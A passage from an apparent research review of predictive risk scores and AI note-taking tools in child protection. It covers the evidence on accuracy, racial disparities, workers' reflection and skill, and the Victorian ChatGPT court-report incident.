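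The measure of false negatives also counts every removal as correct. If caseworkers are too quick to remove Black children, a tool that predicts those removals well will seem accurate, and the estimate of the fair gap will also be wrong. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often removals are mistaken, since investigators never see the score. That argument supports the comparison before and after the tool, but not the estimate of how large the remaining gap is.

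An earlier evaluation found benefits that were less even across racial groups. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the results suggest that decisions to investigate became more accurate, particularly for white children. The evaluation followed the tool for only 17 months and had limited statistical power. Both of its measures also depend on what agencies and callers do, unlike the hospital records in Colorado.

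### The evaluators' ties to the tools

Two of the 2026 Allegheny study's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, helped build the tool. They disclose that the county hired them to develop it and that they still work with the county. They also have interests in a data analytics consulting company. Katherine Rittenhouse, the lead author, discloses no such tie.

Grimon and Mills's trial of the Colorado tool is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Vaithianathan's centre developed the tool and gave the researchers the scores and the record of which families were assigned to which group. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool themselves, and a Princeton research centre funded their project. Because of a coding error by the trial's implementing partner, the assignment of a small share of the children depended on how many siblings they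 had. Grimon and Mills disclose the error and adjust for it, and the two groups were otherwise well balanced.

These ties are a reason to want outside replication, especially since people close to the tools were involved in the published studies most favourable to them. They are not a good reason to dismiss the results, because the hospitals recorded the injuries without regard to the trial, and Grimon and Mills corrected an error that had made their findings on disparities look stronger. Allegheny County accepts requests for its data, so another team could check whether the fall in the racial gap still appears under different assumptions.

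## Effects on reflection and professional skill

The hospital records in the Colorado trial track what happened to children but not how carefully a team thought about a family. Social workers call such careful thinking reflective practice, which means examining one's own assumptions, the missing evidence and rival explanations before and after a decision.

In a hypothetical referral, a teacher reports that a seven-year-old girl has a bruise on her upper arm and has become withdrawn. Her mother's new partner moved in last month, and the screening team's first thought is that he grabbed her.

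A reflective team would notice what it doesn't know, such as when the bruise appeared and whether anyone has asked the girl about it. Someone would suggest another explanation, such as a fall or a fight with her older brother. The team would then phone her teacher to look for a fact that could help them decide between the explanations. The teacher might find a record of a fall from the climbing frame in the school's accident book, and remember that the girl had been withdrawn since September, long before the partner arrived. The team would then have less reason to suspect him of causing the bruise, but it still couldn't explain the months of withdrawal.

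Reflection doesn't have to change the decision, so a team that reflects might still investigate. A long discussion isn't necessarily reflective, because a team can spend ten minutes on questions whose answers would make no difference. An article in the trade magazine Community Care recommends that social workers play devil's advocate with their own views and have supervision in which they can admit to difficulties. A supervisor who mainly checks whether the forms are complete doesn't help with either.

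### How a tool can end a discussion or restart it

Suppose the team opens the score before phoning the teacher, and it is 17. Somebody says that sounds about right, and they go on to the next referral, much as Douglas County's teams did when a score matched their judgment. If the model resembles Douglas County's, it used nothing from the teacher's report, so the team has stopped looking into the fall even though it is as likely an explanation as it was before.

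If a girl's risk score is 3, someone on the team may ask why it is so low, go back to the file and find an earlier report about her brother. The score has then helped the team, even if it badly understates the danger to her. But the team could also go back to the file only to find a reason to dismiss the score, and stop as soon as it has one.

Disagreement with the software therefore prompts workers to reflect on only some of their mistakes. The invented worker in the earlier example judged 200 referrals before seeing the software's recommendations. Her first judgement was wrong on 35 of the 60 referrals where she and the software disagreed, and on 20 of the 140 where they agreed. If she reconsiders only when they disagree, she will not revisit those 20 mistakes.

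An agency could also ask the worker to argue against her own decision in a random tenth of the cases where she and the software agree. That would add 14 discussions, and on average only two would concern a mistake, whereas more than half of the disagreements do. Busy agencies therefore have a good reason to concentrate on disagreements, although this leaves some of the errors that worker and software share undiscovered.

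A tool can also have no influence on the discussion at all, because the worker decides first and fills in the form afterwards.

### Gillingham's research in Queensland

The worry that new child protection workers will learn to complete forms instead of judging families comes largely from Philip Gillingham, a social work researcher in Australia. He studied workers at Queensland's Department of Child Safety, which had adopted the Structured Decision Making questionnaires from the United States.

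Gillingham (2009) focused on the family risk evaluation tool, which was supposed to help the department direct its services to the children who most needed them. He found that practitioners did not use it to make decisions and saw it as "just another form to fill in". The tool therefore failed to direct services as intended, though this doesn't show that its ratings were wrong. The participants thought the department would do better to develop workers' expertise through higher education.

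In 2010, Gillingham and Humphreys described how practitioners used four of the tools when taking in and investigating referrals. Their research was ethnographic and covered what practitioners did in their daily work as well as what they said about it. They concluded that practitioners did not use the tools as the designers intended, and that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise.

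Gillingham then turned to new staff in *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), asking in the subtitle whether agencies are "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". New practitioners seemed to benefit most from the tools because they lacked the experience to know what to do, but they also had the greatest need to learn to judge cases without the tools. He concluded that the tools may impair professional development, and that their effect depends largely on how an organisation regards them in relation to its workers' expertise.

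These papers don't measure a loss of skill. Gillingham did not test workers' judgement before and after the tools arrived, or compare it with that of similar workers elsewhere without them. The three papers also seem to draw on the same doctoral fieldwork, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

The findings are also in tension, because if workers decided first and filled in the form later, the form can't have replaced their thinking. It could still have harmed their development by taking time that new workers could have spent discussing families with experienced colleagues. And if managers check the form but not the reasoning, new workers learn that the form is what counts. If the harm came about in these ways, any paperwork could do the same damage, and better questions on the form would not help much.

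It is unclear whether Queensland still uses Structured Decision Making. Better Care Network's *Queensland child safety department ditches racially biased screening tool* reports that the state quietly dropped it after preliminary research compared its accuracy for Indigenous and non-Indigenous children. But Queensland Child Safety's policy *Structured Decision Making* tells staff to use it alongside professional judgement at designated points in a case. The state may have dropped one of the Structured Decision Making tools and kept others.

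### Whether skill has declined since

Gillingham, Harnett and colleagues (2017) reported a more favourable result than Gillingham's first paper had eight years earlier. For *Decision Making in Child and Family Welfare*, they interviewed 30 frontline practitioners at three non-government agencies in Queensland, who used a range of tools and practice frameworks and generally found them supportive.

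This doesn't refute the earlier work. Non-government agencies support families but don't decide whether the state will investigate them, and their staff were describing different tools. A worker can also find a tool supportive while becoming less able to work without it. At most, the interviews are evidence against the idea that practitioners dislike structure itself.

The innovation charity Nesta argues that the supposed conflict between evidence and professional judgement is outdated. It favours "structured professional judgement", in which professionals still make the decision but use standardised, research-based tools to support it. Nesta's argument is about how agencies should use tools, so it's compatible with Gillingham's finding that one agency used them badly.

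Predictive risk models may weaken a different skill, because new workers can get a score without learning to read a long file. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised this concern about Allegheny County.

So far, the Allegheny evidence gives that fear little support. In Cheng and Chouldechova's study, screeners who had never worked without the tool were as likely as experienced colleagues to investigate more often when a displayed score was too low. Evidently they had either kept the ability to look beyond the score or learned it despite the tool. But they worked beside people who had learned the job before the tool was introduced and could teach them, so an office where everybody learned with the tool might do worse.

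Using a score could even improve workers' skill. Haim and Vaithianathan suggested that the score in the western county they studied may have lost influence because workers had learned to rank families as the model does. If so, the workers would have learned something about long-term risk that they could use when the score was unavailable. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the model's ranking reflects danger to children.

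An agency could test for skill loss by asking workers to forecast what happened in closed cases, without showing them the score. Researchers can grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which for one forecast is:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a worker gives a 30 percent chance of another referral and one occurs, her score is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. If none occurs, her score is 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a worker who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

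According to the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography, Wilkins and Benett used Brier scores in 2025 to grade 581 child and family social workers' predictions about 12 anonymised referrals, so the method is practical with large numbers of staff. To learn whether a tool affects skill, an agency could randomly assign new recruits to train with or without the tool's score for their first six months, then have both groups make predictions about the same closed cases. This would test forecasting but not other skills, such as asking a frightened child the right question.

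### The German software for finding gaps in a file

The German project KAIMo, whose full name translates as "Can an algorithm calculate morally in conflict?", tried to build software around reflection from the start. It brought together philosophers, computer scientists and social work researchers from three Bavarian institutions. The digital research institute bidt funded the project and described it in *How can AI support social work?* while it was still under way.

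German youth welfare offices began 197,800 assessments of possible danger to a child in 2021 and confirmed the suspicion in 30 percent of cases. Researchers on the KAIMo project first reviewed existing software and found much of it too narrow. With some products, a worker enters a few characteristics and receives a recommendation to remove the child from the family. Christopher Koska, the project's coordinator, thought many tools went too far in taking decisions away from workers.

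His team instead wanted software to find blind spots, or subjects missing from a child's file. It would also highlight passages and prompt workers for things they knew but had not written down. In the invented case, such software might point out that the file has no information about the brother, but it would not estimate how likely the girl is to enter foster care.

The researchers needed case files to train the software, and these contain some of the most sensitive information an agency holds. They sent youth welfare offices short descriptions of fictitious cases and asked social workers what they would write at particular points. They combined the resulting synthetic files with real, anonymised ones. This protected families' privacy and let the researchers try to keep known prejudices out of the invented files. However, workers may write differently when no family will read the file and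 no court will rely on it.

When bidt described the project, the team was still programming the software, and a trial in youth welfare offices was to follow. The account includes no results on whether workers noticed more or changed their minds. The research questions bidt lists are about how to express professional and ethical norms in software, and none is about whether its users overlook less. The title of a later chapter by three of the researchers, *AI-assisted reflection in child welfare* (Kraus, Burghardt and Koska, 2024), makes clear that reflection was the aim, but it doesn't show that the team measured it.

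The design is attractive because a warning about missing information doesn't tell the worker what to conclude. But the software can find only the gaps its designers anticipated, and a complete file can still be one-sided. Koska notes that a professional may already have reached an implicit decision when writing the file. If a worker wrote "brother interviewed, no concerns" after deciding that the mother's partner was to blame, the software would find no gap. Workers could also learn to type a sentence under each heading to clear the warnings, which would recreate the problem Gillingham found in Queensland.

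Some of the team's other ideas may not help reflection. Koska said that workers more readily accept AI systems that seem more human, and social workers suggested that the machine could talk to them. A friendly voice may well lead workers to use the software more, but they might also question it less.

Jørgensen and Nissen (2022) examined how the people developing another system, in Copenhagen, understood its purpose. The municipality intended it to support social workers who assess referrals. This kind of study can show which ideas about child protection go into a design, but not whether social workers reason differently once they have the finished software.

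### What Allegheny's workers wanted to see

The most detailed evidence on particular features comes from Allegheny County. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, showed or described ten possible changes to the county's screening tool to nine call screeners and three supervisors. These interviews took place during the same two visits as the researchers' observations of the office. Not everybody had time to discuss every idea:

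| Proposed feature | Workers asked | Workers who thought it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Show what the model used and what it left out | 8 | 6 |
| Show factors the worker may have missed | 7 | 6 |
| Let workers change what goes into the score | 8 | 8 |
| Show the outcomes of similar past cases | 9 | 6 |
| Give workers feedback on their past decisions | 6 | 4 |

The counts are much too small to rank the features, and they reflect what workers expected from a sketch or a description. The researchers did not build the features into the county's tool or measure their effect on decisions. Workers' explanations are more informative than the counts.

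Workers wanted reasons for the score mainly so that they could check them. One supervisor said she would have better grounds for overriding the score if the main reasons were irrelevant to the family. But a list of reasons might not be enough. One screener, who was shown a sample screen saying that this was a mother's fourth referral, asked what was in the earlier reports, because all four might concern the same incident. Neighbours also sometimes report each other in retaliation, and each report can raise the score. In such cases, the number of referrals would correctly explain the score but wouldn't help the worker judge the danger to the child.

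Giving reasons can also make people trust an algorithm too much. Kawakami and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations led people to rely on an algorithm even when it made large errors they might otherwise have noticed. The researchers think simple prompts to reflect may be more promising. The screener's question suggests a practical compromise, which is to link each reason to the original record so that a worker can read the record as well as count it.

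All eight workers who discussed changing the model's inputs liked the idea. The county required them to include relatives who were no longer in the child's life, even those who had died. A supervisor also wanted to allow for a father who had gone to prison ten years earlier and had since become "a productive citizen". If removing the father's record lowered a score from 17 to 11, the worker would at least know which input to dispute.

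She could also keep removing facts until the score agreed with her. This would be a more elaborate way of filling in the form after deciding, and nobody would have tested how accurate the altered scores were. Two screeners worried that their choices might be biased and suggested showing the supervisor both the original and altered scores. One supervisor proposed making workers explain each change in writing. These safeguards would probably prevent the crudest manipulation, but Allegheny's workers already found it tedious to explain overrides.

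Workers disagreed more about how the tool should show uncertainty. Some thought a curve over the range of possible scores would send them back to the referral. Two said they would just use the score at the peak, and another expected to be even more confused. They preferred a warning that a case was unusual, with reasons. One screener recalled a child with serious behavioural health problems and a low score, whose treatment had been in another county and so was missing from the data. A warning about missing records could have explained the low score. Such a warning is close to KAIMo's idea and seems the most promising of the proposals for reflection, because it gives the worker something definite to find out.

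### Similar cases and feedback on outcomes

Workers disagreed about the proposal to show similar past cases. Some hoped it would make decisions more consistent or help them justify a recommendation. One supervisor objected, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." A screener feared people would assume that similar families must have similar futures, and so repeat old biases.

The sketch's sample was also too small, because it showed the outcomes of only the three most similar cases. If families like this one have a 35 percent chance of removal, the chance that none of the three children was removed is 0.65³, or about 27 percent. A worker who saw that all three stayed home might find that more persuasive than a percentage based on thousands of cases. Showing the outcomes of 100 similar families would be less vivid but much less misleading.

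Some of Allegheny's workers wanted feedback on their own decisions because it could help them build skill, but others feared that managers would use it against them. One supervisor had no interest in what happened after a referral left the call centre, because there was already too much to worry about.

Workers also disagreed about what should count as a good result. One screener pointed out that foster care is usually the harshest step the agency takes, but may be right in a severe case. A supervisor wanted to count only outcomes within 90 days, since a child may enter care much later for reasons no screener could have predicted, such as the death of a single mother. Even within 90 days, the agency would learn little about the families that workers had screened out.

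Chance also makes feedback harder to interpret. A worker who screens out 50 children, each with a 5 percent chance of removal, should expect two or three removals even if all 50 decisions were sensible. If she hears only about those children, she may become more cautious without becoming more accurate. She could judge her decisions more fairly if she saw results grouped by risk, with the expected number of removals beside the actual number.

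Experiments outside child welfare show that feedback can make people's decisions worse. Liang and colleagues describe one in which participants looked at students' grades and guessed who had made the honours roll. They had a simple rule that was right 70 percent of the time, and the researchers warned some of them that people who tried to beat it usually did worse. Most departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than if they had followed it. They departed from it more when they received feedback, and some may have treated each failure of the rule as a sign that they could do better.

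### Judging first, and what training can teach

Douglas County and the Danish pilot had workers form a view before seeing the score. This order may make people less likely to adopt the score without thinking, but more likely to defend the view they have already stated. Neither study compared workers who judged first with workers who saw the score first, so neither can show what effect the order had.

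The team might keep the benefit and reduce the drawback by writing down its decision, and one fact that would change it, before opening the score. In the invented case, that fact might be a record of a fall at school. The team would then have a specific reason to return to the file or phone the teacher, whatever the score is. This proposal needs testing, and the written step could easily become another box that workers fill with a stock phrase.

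Gillingham's participants wanted training in how to assess families, whereas much recent writing on AI in social work recommends training about the software. In a 2026 review of 53 articles, Gardiner and colleagues noted that social workers need specific training to critically evaluate what AI contributes, according to the summary in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography.

Liang and colleagues' experiments suggest that such training should show workers how their own accuracy compares with the software's, though the participants were lay people doing visual tasks, such as sorting mammograms into cancerous and normal. The researchers told everyone how accurate the algorithm was, and varied the training and feedback across the experiments. People remained poor at the hardest images even with more practice, but learning how their own accuracy compared with the algorithm's helped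 them use it selectively.

Few screeners know how their accuracy compares with the model's. An agency could use closed cases to show them how well they and the model each predict another referral, both for families with long files and for families with none. The lesson from the students may not fully transfer to screeners, since Liang and colleagues note that experts tend to reject advice more than lay people do, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. Screeners also know things about a family that the model doesn't use, whereas the students and the algorithm judged the same image.

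### Better reasoning and better outcomes

An agency that cares about both how well its workers reason and what happens to children has to measure both, because either can be good without the other. A team can reason carefully about a girl with a bruise, screen out the referral, and learn a month later that an uncle nobody had mentioned has hurt her. If a software default sends caseworkers to more children who need help, those children benefit even when the screener accepted the default only to save time.

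The Colorado trial has the best evidence so far on outcomes, but its only evidence of workers' reasoning is typed notes. The Douglas County recordings captured workers' reasoning but not what later happened to the families. Neither trial tested whether workers who had become used to the software judged families better or worse without it.

Researchers could measure reasoning more directly by recording screening meetings randomly assigned to have the score or not. They would delete every mention of the score from the transcripts, then ask experienced social workers to mark whether the team named an important missing fact, considered a rival explanation and revised its first impression. Douglas County's 41 usable recordings come from a trial of this kind. But even if they were split evenly between the two groups, researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference in reasoning, of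 about 0.9 standard deviations. A new study would need to record several hundred meetings to detect a modest difference.

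## Reliance on AI-written notes, summaries and advice

Some social workers now use software that records their conversations with families and drafts the notes. When a worker sees a risk score, she can compare it with her own view and override it. With a draft, she gets a page of text, most of it probably right, and changes whatever looks wrong. If she changes nothing, her agency can't tell how carefully she checked it.

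Missing facts are harder to catch than false statements, because a worker will notice that a fact is missing only if she remembers it or goes back to the source. For example, a summary might contain 40 statements, two of them false, and leave out three important facts. If the worker corrects both false statements but restores none of the missing facts, a manager who checks the summary line by line will find it completely accurate, although three of its five faults remain.

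The usual measures of reliance don't work well for AI-written drafts either, because a worker who opens a finished one may never have stated a first judgement.

### One home visit, from recording to court report

In an invented case, a social worker visits a mother and her four-year-old son and records the conversation. The worker asks about the mother's former partner, who has been violent. "He doesn't stay here any more," the mother says. "Only when I'm on nights." While the mother is talking, the boy goes quiet and moves behind the sofa.

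| Stage | What it contains | How the error enters or grows | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The voices | The boy's reaction makes no sound | The social worker |
| Transcript | "He doesn't stay here any more" | A boiling kettle drowns out the second sentence | The social worker, or anyone who replays the recording |
| Summary | The former partner no longer stays at the home | The mother's claim becomes a fact | The social worker, or the mother if she sees the notes |
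| Assessment | The mother has ended contact with him, which is a strength | The draft infers more than she said | A manager who asks for the evidence |
| Court report | The mother consistently protects her son from him | Polished wording adds certainty | Lawyers or the judge, by questioning the mother |

The social worker is by far the best placed to catch the error, because she heard the missing sentence and saw the boy. The manager and the lawyers mostly compare documents that broadly agree with each other. The mother could correct the notes, but the mistake is in her favour. Her son, who may be alone with a violent man whenever she works nights, is too young to read the notes.

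Social workers also leave things out of their own notes, and a transcript may well be more complete than notes written the next day. But a worker has to recall a visit to write about it, whereas she can approve an AI-written draft without recalling much. While writing, she might also notice that she forgot to ask something important, such as where a child sleeps. Relying on drafts could plausibly weaken critical thinking in these ways, but none of the research on these tools described below measured that effect.

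### The doll in a Victorian court report

One well-documented failure involves a report that a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria drafted with ChatGPT in about September 2023. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), examined the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). The report was meant to help the Children's Court decide on longer-term protection for a young child, whom it had already removed under interim orders. The child's parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child.

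The report first described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll among the parents' strengths, because they had provided "age-appropriate toys".

The worker claimed to check and edit ChatGPT's text. A team manager also reviewed and signed off the report before it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a legal officer in the child protection department read it and became suspicious because of its odd language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC concluded that the mistakes had not changed any decision about the child.

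A reader could have found this error without having met the family, because one part of the report contradicted another, but the worker and the manager both missed it. They would have been even less likely to notice an omission like the lost sentence about night shifts, which creates no contradiction in the report.

The report's style helped reveal the use of AI. It had American spellings, and its language was sometimes too elaborate for a court report and sometimes nonsensical. A newer model might not make the mistake about the doll, but it would probably also write more smoothly, so a lawyer would have less reason to look closely at any mistakes that remained.

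The worker had used ChatGPT to save time and make the writing look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. The worker denied entering personal information, but colleagues described a demonstration that used clients' names. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names for this report too, and so had disclosed confidential information to OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT.

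Senior staff then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months. They found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100, or about 13 percent. This figure could be too high, because the reviewers often struggled to tell ChatGPT's writing from ordinary poor practice and sometimes disagreed with each other, or too low, because a careful user would leave few signs. The reviewers thought that none of the other documents had the same potential to distort a risk assessment. OVIC agreed after reading nine examples.

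Nearly 900 of the department's about 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The department's logs did not show what they typed. The chief information officer emailed them to ask how they were using such tools, and ten replied.

OVIC found serious breaches of the department's duties to keep personal information accurate and secure, and it made six orders:

- Tell child protection staff by 24 September 2024 not to use web-based AI text tools, or similar external ones, for their work.
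- Block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grammarly, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026.
- Scan regularly for similar new tools over the same period, so that it could block them too.
- Prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot over the same period.
- Notify OVIC when each of these measures was in place.
- Report on how well they were working every six months, from March 2025 to September 2026.

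The department accepted the orders but called the case an isolated incident. It could ask OVIC to lift a block early if it had strong evidence of better controls. All six orders concern access to the software, and none requires managers to check reports more carefully before signing them.

### Adoption and time saved in Britain

British councils have adopted AI transcription quickly. These tools turn recorded speech into text, and some also write summaries or recommendations or produce documents in the format a council's systems need, according to *Transcribing trust*, a project page from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in early 2025. Parker (2025), in an article also titled *Transcribing trust*, describes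 products including Magic Notes, made by Beam, and Minute, which the UK government's AI team made for councils.

The number of councils that have the tools doesn't show how many workers use them. Stephen Morgan runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland. He said at a February 2026 webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that his council had trained 1,100 staff to use Magic Notes but did not require them to use it. About 300 were using it regularly nine or ten months into the full rollout.

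Morgan said that a pilot had saved "up to nine hours a week on average", so nine hours could be the average or the maximum. The pilot was in an adult protection team with many vacancies. An earlier exercise found that the council's children and families staff worked nine hours a week more than they were paid for and spent about a third of their time on administration. If they are paid for 35 hours, they worked 44 and spent about 15 of those on administration, so saving nine hours would remove 60 percent of it. Some people may have saved that much, but the figure is the council's own, and Morgan described no comparison group.

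The Ada Lovelace Institute, which does not sell these tools, interviewed 39 people at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026). Most were social workers who had used the tools in adult or children's services. Most interviewees agreed that the tools saved time. Oliver Bruff, an Institute researcher, told the CELCIS webinar that some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there.

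Keir Starmer had claimed as prime minister that AI tools could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork. The largest savings reported in these interviews were about that size. The interviewees had experience of the tools, so the study may have missed colleagues who gave up on them early or never tried them.

### Errors found and how carefully workers check

Interviewees also told the Institute about bias and invented content in care records. These accounts show that such errors happen but not how often, and workers could report only the errors they had noticed.

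Better evidence on omissions comes from research outside child protection. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that when AI tools summarised case notes, words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men than of women. The tools were more likely to leave out women's needs, or describe them in milder terms, than similar needs in men. A social worker checking one woman's summary would have little chance of spotting this, because every sentence in it might be true and the pattern appears only when many summaries are compared.

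The Institute found that social workers assume full responsibility for what the tools produce, but how carefully they check it is less clear. Their views of the tools' reliability and of what human review involves "vary significantly", according to the Institute's findings as quoted on the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* page. Information for Practice's summary, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*, says they also lack training and guidance. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Councils mostly measure productivity, according to Government Transformation, and those figures will look best where workers spend the least time checking the output.

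Checking a draft thoroughly would cancel out the time the tool saves. If a worker normally spends an hour writing up a one-hour visit and the tool halves that, she saves 30 minutes, but listening to the whole recording again would take 60. In practice she will check the draft against her memory, which is good that evening but much worse after a week of other visits. For CASCAIDr, checking is work in itself, so an agency should count the time spent on it before announcing how much time it has saved.

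Dumfries and Galloway requires staff to edit every note and take ownership of it before copying it into the case system. First-line managers also check that records are personal to the child and do not look as though AI wrote them. Checking that records are personal is useful, but checking that they do not look AI-written may have an unwanted effect. Odd language alerted the legal officer in Victoria, and a worker who rewrites a draft until it sounds like her own can remove that warning sign while leaving errors in place.

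Public acceptance of these tools seems to depend on whether a person checks their output. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,127 carers in England each read about one of three situations, chosen at random: the social worker took notes by hand, used Magic Notes and checked its summary, or used Magic Notes without checking its summary. Slides from the CELCIS webinar show significant differences on every measure, including privacy and whether the notes gave enough information for a fair decision. Participants were fairly happy with the AI notes if a person had checked them and strongly disliked them if nobody had. The experiment measured opinions about a described check, so a council can't use it to judge whether its own workers' checks find errors.

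A council could measure how often workers miss errors in AI-written drafts by planting some. It could give workers recordings of acted visits with drafts that, for example, include five false statements and omit five facts, and count how many of each they catch. This would give a rate of over-reliance for written text, which interviews can't provide. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice* that the tools need robust testing, regulation and guidance, and warns that the consequences could be serious if workers do not review the output properly.

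### ChatGPT and 581 social workers

Workers can also ask a chatbot for its opinion of a family. In *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, Wilkins and Benett (2025) tested how accurate such opinions are as forecasts. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 twelve anonymised referrals that one English local authority had received in 2020, and told it to answer as an experienced child protection social worker. In an earlier survey, 581 social workers had answered the same questions about the same referrals.

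Two questions were the same for every referral: what the authority would do in response, and what kind of plan the child would have within 12 weeks. Three more were specific to the family. One referral concerned an 11-year-old boy whose uncle was reportedly selling drugs in the family home, and one of its questions was whether the boy would come into care within six months.

The researchers graded the forecasts with a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every option. It runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and lower is still better. In an example from the paper, someone gives a 12 percent chance to no further action, 60 percent to an assessment, 2 percent to emergency removal and 26 percent to something else. If the authority carries out an assessment, the score is:

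0.12² + (0.60 − 1)² + 0.02² + 0.26² ≈ 0.24

The paper gives 0.32 for this example because it combines the three wrong options into a single 40 percent forecast, which doesn't follow its own formula.

Someone who gave every option the same probability would score 0.75 on a question with four options and 0.50 on a yes-or-no question. Each referral had two four-option questions and three yes-or-no questions, so that person would average 0.60 if the researchers followed their formula and weighted the questions equally. ChatGPT averaged 0.42 and the social workers 0.49, both better because lower scores mean more accurate predictions. The best social worker scored 0.22 and the worst 1.55.

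Wilkins and Benett report that ChatGPT beat the social workers' average on 11 of the 12 referrals, although on one of the 11 both scores round to 0.34. Its overall lead was 0.068, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.140 (p = 0.065). That interval includes both no lead and a lead twice as large as the one observed, so the results are not enough to conclude that ChatGPT was better.

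They don't show that it was equally good either. To show equivalence, researchers first have to choose a difference too small to matter, such as 0.05 in either direction, and then find that the whole interval lies within those limits. This interval extends to 0.140, well beyond that range.

Although the study included 581 social workers, it used only 12 referrals, and another 12 might have given a different result. The statistical test also treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, although both came from the same referrals. It had 32 degrees of freedom, but two groups of 12 would give 22. Comparing the published scores referral by referral gives an average difference of 0.065, with an interval from about 0 to 0.13, so the result is still borderline.

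Even a clear win would have had limited relevance for an agency today. Newer models have replaced version 3.5 and could do better or worse on these questions. Several questions were also about what the authority would do, such as whether it would hold a strategy meeting, rather than whether a child was in danger. Agencies also often make decisions in teams. The average of colleagues' forecasts scores at least as well as the average of their individual scores, so a team might have narrowed the gap.

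No social worker in the study saw ChatGPT's answers, so the study provides no evidence on whether workers would follow such advice or could tell good forecasts from bad ones.

### Whether paperwork is a safe place to start

Wilkins and Benett see some promise in AI for "mundane" tasks and think specially built language models could summarise long texts. Many practitioners would probably agree, since even the British interviewees who opposed scoring systems were interested in help with administration.

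Workers may be less guarded with a writing tool than with a risk score because a score of 19 looks like a judgement about a family, which people argue with, while a summary looks like clerical work. Morgan described Magic Notes as a Dictaphone and typist in one and said that his council does not use it to analyse data. But he also said that it produces a list of actions from a supervision meeting, and making such a list means deciding what was agreed and what was only a passing remark. CASCAIDr also takes the view that AI records are not neutral administration.

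Errors in notes can also spread to other software. Two of the tools in Snow's study used case notes to assess families. If the summary of the invented visit went into such a tool, the false statement about the former partner might lower the boy's risk score. The next worker would find a reassuring summary and a low score, and could easily mistake them for two separate pieces of evidence.

AI-written notes can easily include judgements. The researcher Singh Cooner, quoted in Community Care's *AI in social work* (2025), says the tools have benefits if workers use them "with a critical eye". He discusses an assessment with a family history and a plan for intervention, which is far more than a record of what people said. Social Work England, the regulator, commissioned Research in Practice's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* partly to learn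 how prepared workers are. The regulator's *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025) has a separate section on critical thinking and professional judgement.

Singh Cooner also makes the main argument for the tools, asking why workers wouldn't use them if they allow more time with families and children. The Institute's interviews provide some support for this. One social worker used the time she saved to message children and ask about their day at school, beyond the contact the law required. Others felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. Some could work normal hours for the first time in years, which might help an agency keep experienced staff.

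A worker who looks at a child instead of a laptop may also notice more. In the invented case, the tool could be the reason the social worker saw the boy move behind the sofa, and a fair assessment would weigh that benefit against the sentence the tool lost.

Whether the time saved goes to families depends on managers. Morgan said he had ruled out using the tool to cut costs, but that some other areas had used the time saved to give social workers more cases. His council planned to repeat its study of staff time after a year of full use. The repeat study should show whether staff spend more time with children, but without a comparison group it will be hard to tell how much of any change is due to the tool.

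A council could also use a few of the saved minutes to adapt the idea of writing down a decision before opening a score. Before opening the draft, the worker would write one sentence on what worried her most and one on anything she saw that the recorder could not pick up. This is untested too, but it would give her a first judgement to compare with the draft, and a manager could check whether the assessment mentioned the boy behind the sofa.
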